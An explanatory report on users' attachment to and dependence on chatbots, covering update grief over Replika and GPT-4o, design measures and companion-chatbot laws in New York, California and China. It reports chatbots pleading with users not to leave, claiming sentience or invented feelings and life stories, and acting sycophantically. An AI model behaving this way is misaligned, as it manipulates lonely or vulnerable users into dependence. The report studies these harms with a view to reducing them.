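People who talk to a chatbot for months can become attached to its manner, which the company can change overnight. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some of them experienced it as romantic rejection. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their Replika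 than to their best human friend.

Boles describes a newer study in which De Freitas and his colleagues compared the Replika change with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Some users said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts about this kind of loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

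These are counts of words in posts, not diagnoses. People who post in such forums are probably keener users than most, and some may have come only because they were upset.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the model for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though the share was presumably higher among those who could choose it.

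The protest over losing GPT-4o was only partly about grief. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for practical tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another objected to losing the right to "pick who I talk to". The posts came from 381 accounts, so a few very active people could have shaped the results.

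*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equally good alternative. A post could count towards two of these. Many people were therefore defending a product they liked or objecting to how OpenAI had treated them.

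It is also unclear what users had lost. Many described the newer models as cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT models, disputes that explanation in its title. Perhaps some people missed the older models' familiar manner more than their warmth.

### What does this grief show?

Harvard D3 lists four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort, feeling secure enough because of them to face the world, and being distressed at losing them. Grief after an update is good evidence that a user valued that particular chatbot and didn't see the updated version as a replacement.

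Grief over losing a chatbot isn't good evidence that the relationship was harmful or that the person had been talking too much. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. Someone who feels no grief may still have a problem, since people can lose control of their use without being attached to a particular chatbot.

*What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of an MIT Media Lab paper on five online communities, reports that when a companion changed, users' distress depended more on how they interpreted the change than on the change itself. Many thought of their companion as separate from the company and the model behind it. Someone who believes the companion survived an update may suffer less than someone who believes it died.

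The episodes reveal a risk that friendships don't have. Lange's *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* argues that relationships with AI companions have three parties, because the provider controls what the companion is. A friend can change or leave, but no company can rewrite her personality.

### When is a long conversation too long?

Talking to a chatbot for longer than planned doesn't show that anything went wrong. A woman who meant to spend fifteen minutes plotting a detective story with a chatbot may spend three hours and think it was the best evening of her week. But her wanting to continue isn't enough to show that the use is good for her, since Kirk and colleagues' trial suggested that people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less. Several other kinds of evidence would help distinguish valued use from over-engagement.

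Researchers could ask people at the start of a conversation how long they mean to stay, then ask them the next day whether they are glad they stayed that long. Someone who often stays longer than planned and often regrets it is probably over-engaged. This test would miss people whom a chatbot has convinced of something false, because they may have no regrets. That matters because Moore and colleagues found that conversations ran longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. The test could also wrongly include people who are just embarrassed about talking to a machine.

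**Failed attempts to cut down.** Setting a limit and repeatedly breaking it, or deleting an app and reinstalling it, is stronger evidence than regret because the person has tried to act on a decision. The participants who kept writing while saying they were leaving showed a mild version of this, but only for a minute or two.

Late-night conversations with a chatbot may keep people awake, but people with insomnia may talk to one because they are already awake. Randomised trials can separate these explanations. The French trial and Zhao and colleagues' trial did this for time with other people, and both suggested that AI use displaces some of it. Neither trial shows which conversations the participants would have wanted to cut short.

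A company could switch off its chatbot's teasers or pleas for a random half of its users. If those people talked less and were just as satisfied, the extra time had probably been worth little to them. If they missed the extra time, they had valued at least some of it. ByteDance already runs such experiments on its suggested questions, so it would only need to ask people afterwards whether they were glad they had started talking.

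## Can design or law reduce dependence, and would a more reciprocal chatbot help?

A chatbot could become more reciprocal by disagreeing with its user, talking about itself, or needing something from the user. Disagreement would probably prevent some harm, though not for every kind of user. A chatbot that talks about itself seems more likely to make people attached than better off, and one with real needs could be harder to leave. Laws in New York, California and China rely largely on reminders after two or three hours of continuous use, but people can depend on a chatbot without ever talking to it for that long in one sitting.

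### Three kinds of reciprocity

The friend in the choir conversation differed from the chatbot in three ways. She brought up the conductor, whom the man hadn't mentioned, she talked about leaving her own choir, and she needed someone to look at a flat with her. A developer could try to build any one of these into a chatbot without the others.

*Independence of judgement* means that the chatbot disagrees when it has reason to and raises what the user left out. The best argument for it comes from Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, in which people found the rule five times as often when the chatbot's examples didn't depend on their guess. The *FIGS* tests also suggest that a chatbot can be firmer without being colder.

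But a chatbot that disagrees may be wrong, especially about a marriage it has heard about from only one side. Contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, and a user who dislikes being contradicted can switch to a more agreeable product. Independence could also backfire with someone who already follows the chatbot. The man who sends whatever message it drafts would probably follow its stronger opinions too, so it would help him more if the chatbot asked what he wanted to say before it wrote anything.

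In *simulated personal sharing*, a chatbot tells stories about itself and expresses feelings. Someone ashamed of losing a job may find it easier to talk to a partner that seems to have been through the same thing. But the stories are invented, and companion apps aren't the only products that tell them. Nicolaus (2026), in *KI-Chatbots*, reports on tests by Germany's federation of consumer organisations. In one, Meta AI wrote fondly of a moment in the kitchen when the user had soup and it imagined itself alongside them with a salad. ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI sent a 13-year-old messages such as "That makes me sad to read" (in German). The media psychologist Katrin Döveling told Nicolaus that chatbots can make it easier to talk about problems and help people order their thoughts, but that humanlike behaviour can lead users to trust them, which she called "really dangerous".

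*Real stakes* would mean that something matters to the chatbot, as the flat mattered to the friend. If Li is right that people become less lonely partly by caring for someone else, a chatbot that needed care might help more than one that only gives it. But researchers have no agreed way to check whether a chatbot needs anything. A developer who created such needs would also give the chatbot its own reason to keep people talking. A plea such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" would be even harder to ignore if it were true, and some users already feel guilty about companions they know are artificial.

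It would be safer for a chatbot to encourage people to support each other than to seek support for itself. For example, it could ask a lonely man whether his neighbour still needs a lift to the hospital. The chatbot would not have to invent feelings, and somebody would benefit from his help.

### Do people open up to a chatbot that opens up?

People usually reveal more about themselves to a chatbot that discloses something first. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2000 study in which Moon found this effect with a computer. *I Hear You, I Feel You* (Lee, Yamashita and colleagues, 2020) found it with a chatbot. In a 2023 study by Park and colleagues, people were also more satisfied with a chatbot that disclosed things and more willing to use it again. These benefits depended on whether the disclosure seemed relevant and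 appropriate. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), a review, describes studies in which small talk, or asking for information one piece at a time, also led people to reveal more.

Oh and colleagues tested a more elaborate kind of sharing. They analysed conversations in which 170 people discussed their worries about work with one of three versions of GPT-4o:

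- The first version had no personal history.
- The second could make brief, general remarks such as "I've felt that too".
- The third had an invented life story. Software asked about the person's worry and wrote five characters who had faced something similar, and the participant chose one to talk to.

One such character was a 26-year-old computer science graduate who had struggled to get into AI research. Rapport ratings rose from the first version to the second and again to the third, most clearly in how personally relevant the conversation felt. People also found the version with a life story more engaging.

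The invented past may not have caused these gains. Only the third group chose its partner, and the characters may have given more specific advice because each came with an account of how it had solved the problem. A chatbot could honestly give much of the same advice by describing how real graduates found research jobs, without claiming to be one. To test whether the false claim of experience adds anything, researchers would need to compare the same story told in the first and third person.

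The study also doesn't show whether anyone was better off, because its questionnaire covered rapport and the experience of a single conversation, not mood, loneliness or dependence. Saying more to a chatbot isn't a benefit in itself. In Zhang and colleagues' first survey, companionship users who disclosed more reported lower well-being, though this doesn't prove that disclosure is harmful.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing longer-term effects. Its warm chatbots increased attachment without improving psychosocial health. They also claimed lived experience and gradually disclosed more about themselves, techniques that also raise rapport in a single session. The warm chatbots made people more comfortable sharing personal information, but only by 2.5 points out of 100, and the average was already 68.2. Being assigned to discuss personal matters instead of policy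 raised comfort by 6.7 points.

Kirk and colleagues' chatbots differed in humour, warmth and probably sycophancy, so we can't tell how much of the attachment came from the invented disclosures. Developers who add such disclosures to build rapport should still expect some extra attachment, and there is little evidence of a lasting benefit.

### Which design measures have researchers tested on people?

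Some measures have evidence from people who used a chatbot, while others have evidence only from tests of what models write or from software that analyzes transcripts. In the table, "none found" means no known trial has tested the measure on users, though one may exist.

| Measure | Effect on users | Effect on replies, or accuracy on transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler tone | Less separation distress, but no difference in psychosocial health (Kirk and colleagues) | Less sycophancy in the same model |
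| Less automatic agreement | A stronger preference for advice from friends and family than with a sycophantic chatbot (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Less sycophancy, with little loss of warmth under the best prompt (Pulipaka and colleagues) |
| Plain goodbyes | People left 26 to 82 seconds sooner than after a manipulative reply (De Freitas and colleagues) | Not applicable |
| No memory between conversations | The chatbot seemed slightly less like a friend, with little other change (Kirk and colleagues) | Less sycophancy in three of five models without a profile of the user (Jain and colleagues) |
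| Less earlier conversation in the context | None found | Fewer replies that shared delusions or encouraged a personal bond (Moore and colleagues) |
| Break reminders | None found | Not applicable |
| Prompts towards other people | None found | None found |
| Detecting heavy reliance | None found for acting on the result | Good scores on test messages, but probably many false alarms in ordinary use (Nguyen and colleagues) |

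A cooler tone has the best evidence for reducing dependence, and it seems to put users off less than a company might fear. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the cold chatbots just as helpful as the warm ones and, by the end of the month, almost as engaging. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot in the long run. A company that compares two tones in a single session could therefore choose the warmer one for an advantage that mostly fades.

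The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did, so someone who confides in a formal chatbot every night may still come to rely on it. A cold chatbot can also hurt people, as the coldest version did to some people who said goodbye to it.

The results for memory suggest that removing it would do little to reduce attachment directly. Removing memory might still make some chatbots less sycophantic, which matters more for a user with a false belief than for one who is only fond of the chatbot. But a user who has already explained her divorce may not want to explain it again in each new conversation.

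Encouraging people to contact friends and family makes sense if chatbots do harm by replacing human company. The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues gives this idea some support, but it measured time with others using one question about an average day in the past week, and an hour with a colleague counted the same as an hour with a close friend. A reminder to ring someone can also help only users who have someone to ring. In Li's trial, students became less lonely after the researchers paired them with another student, rather than just suggesting that they contact someone.

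The acceptable error rate for detecting dependence depends on what happens to the users who are flagged. If four out of five of them don't need a warning, sending a short message does little harm. Locking their accounts would do far more, particularly to someone who had just mentioned a bad day.

Companies have taken some of these steps, but their statements about them are weaker evidence than a trial. OpenAI planned break reminders. In 2026 it also supported a California bill that limits children's time with chatbots, saying that the bill "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Anthropic measured the problem in its study of Claude conversations, but the study doesn't show that the company has reduced it. In De Freitas and colleagues' farewell tests, the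 companion app Flourish never tried to stop a user from leaving, so a companion app can evidently do without such replies.

### What do the laws require?

Three sets of rules in force at the end of 2026 deal directly with companion chatbots. The legal texts come from AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) for California, and, for China, the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

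| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | China, interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Who must get regular reminders | All users | Users the operator knows are minors | All users |
| How often | At the start (at most once a day), then at least every three hours | At least every three hours | After every two hours of continuous use |
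| What the reminder is about | The user isn't talking to a human | Taking a break, and the chatbot isn't human | How long the user has been talking |
| Rules specifically on dependence | None | None | Providers must not induce it and must warn users who show signs of it |
| Main penalties | Up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Usually up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health |

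New York and California also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. That may be the most important part of both laws, but it concerns emergencies rather than dependence.

New York's law defines an AI companion as a system that does all three of the following: remembers earlier interactions, sustains a dialogue about personal matters, and asks unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user. Day, the chatbot that kept asking people about their lives, would probably meet the last condition. A chatbot that only agrees with whatever the user says might not, and so could fall outside the law, even though that kind is the most likely to feed a delusional spiral. The law also excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general-purpose assistant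 could argue that its product is exempt.

That exclusion could matter a great deal. A third of the UK adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Of those, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

California's SB 243 has a broader definition, which covers any chatbot that gives humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity, which would be hard to claim about an assistant that people also confide in. But it requires break reminders only for minors. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required companies to remind every user that the chatbot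 wasn't human, and to take reasonable steps to prevent it from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. The final law omits these requirements.

California has since passed a stricter law for children, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires the following default settings for users under 18 from 1 July 2027, which only a parent can change:

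- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day
- no push notifications
- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming emotions, flattering a child excessively, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often. These rules match the research on dependence much more closely than SB 243 does, because they cover simulated feelings and sycophancy as well as time spent chatting.

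SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, including the break reminder, and does not set a later date for the deletion to take effect. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old reminder may lapse six months before the new limits begin.

China's measures go furthest in protecting adults. They apply to services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not to work assistants or customer service without such interaction. Providers may not aim to replace social contact or induce dependence. When they find that a user is becoming dependent, they must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI. They can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

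Two provisions closely match problems researchers have found. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to hold them back, which would rule out pleas such as "You're leaving already?" Providers must also, where possible, tell users before closing a service. This would give people some time to prepare, though it wouldn't prevent grief.

The scope of the ban on inducing dependence is less clear. In City-Yuwa's translation, it seems to cover excessive flattery that both causes dependence and damages the user's real relationships, while in Just Security's English summary either effect is enough. On the narrower reading, a provider might escape the ban if a dependent user still saw his friends. The fines are also small for a large company. Two days of New York's maximum daily fine would about equal the highest Chinese fine, although Chinese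 regulators can also order a service to close.

It will be hard to tell whether any of these laws works. New York's doesn't require companies to report any data. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report how often they referred users to crisis services, but nothing about dependence or time spent. Chinese providers must include figures on usage time in safety assessments, which go to regulators, not the public. The audits required by SB 1119 may eventually provide more evidence, because auditors must describe any tests of whether a company's protections were effective. The first audits of chatbots already on the market aren't due until 2029.

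### Would reminders reach the right people?

Suppose a student talks to a chatbot from eleven at night until three in the morning. Under New York's rule, the first reminder after the opening notice could come as late as two. Under China's, he would get reminders at one and three. A woman who talks to her companion chatbot for twenty minutes nine times a day spends three hours on it, but none of her sessions is long enough to trigger a reminder under either rule.

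She may be more typical of people who feel dependent. In Milton and colleagues' survey, those people used chatbots more often than the others, but not for longer at a time. The pattern could differ among people with an emotional need. Still, a limit on total daily use, like California's future two-hour limit, would count the frequent short sessions that a session timer misses.

Users may also ignore the reminders. Many people close pop-ups without reading them, and one that appears at the same point every night is easy to dismiss. Telling people that a chatbot isn't human helps only if they had forgotten or doubted it. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants may have needed to hear that, since all 19 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. But many attached users already know that they are talking to a chatbot, and hearing it again could make a lonely person feel foolish.

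Firmer limits are harder to ignore, but they are riskier for isolated people. A chatbot that locks after an hour may cut someone off while they are describing a panic attack and nobody else is awake. Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up AI for two weeks, and their mood did not get significantly worse. But most of them used it for work, so the result is weak evidence about someone whose main conversation of the day is with a chatbot. A limit that gave ten minutes' warning and let the person finish would probably do less harm than a sudden stop.

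Age is a crude way to decide who needs protection. Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Chinese measures for defining vulnerable groups by a single standard and propose taking people's mental state into account. Their proposal would fit the evidence better, because a depressed man of 40 may be at more risk than a contented girl of 16. However, the provider would have to infer his mental state from his private conversations using software that makes mistakes, and he may not want a company to do that.

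Adults may also object that how they spend their evenings is their own business. According to Xin (辛, 2026) in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, the American laws mostly leave the relationship to the user's choice and step in for emergencies such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their social relationships too. SB 1119 narrows this difference for children. It could also affect adults, because a company that doesn't check ages must apply the children's limits to every user until it knows that the user is an adult. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, an earlier bill on children's use of chatbots, partly because it imposed "such broad restrictions", according to his message in a California Legislature document.

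The objection is stronger against some rules than others. A reminder takes a few seconds to dismiss, while a time limit overrides what the person wants at that moment. China's rule on leaving applies only once the user has asked to go, so it doesn't override what he wants. The objection is also weaker against a limit that an adult sets for himself in the afternoon for that night, because the app is enforcing his own decision, provided he can't switch the limit off with one tap.
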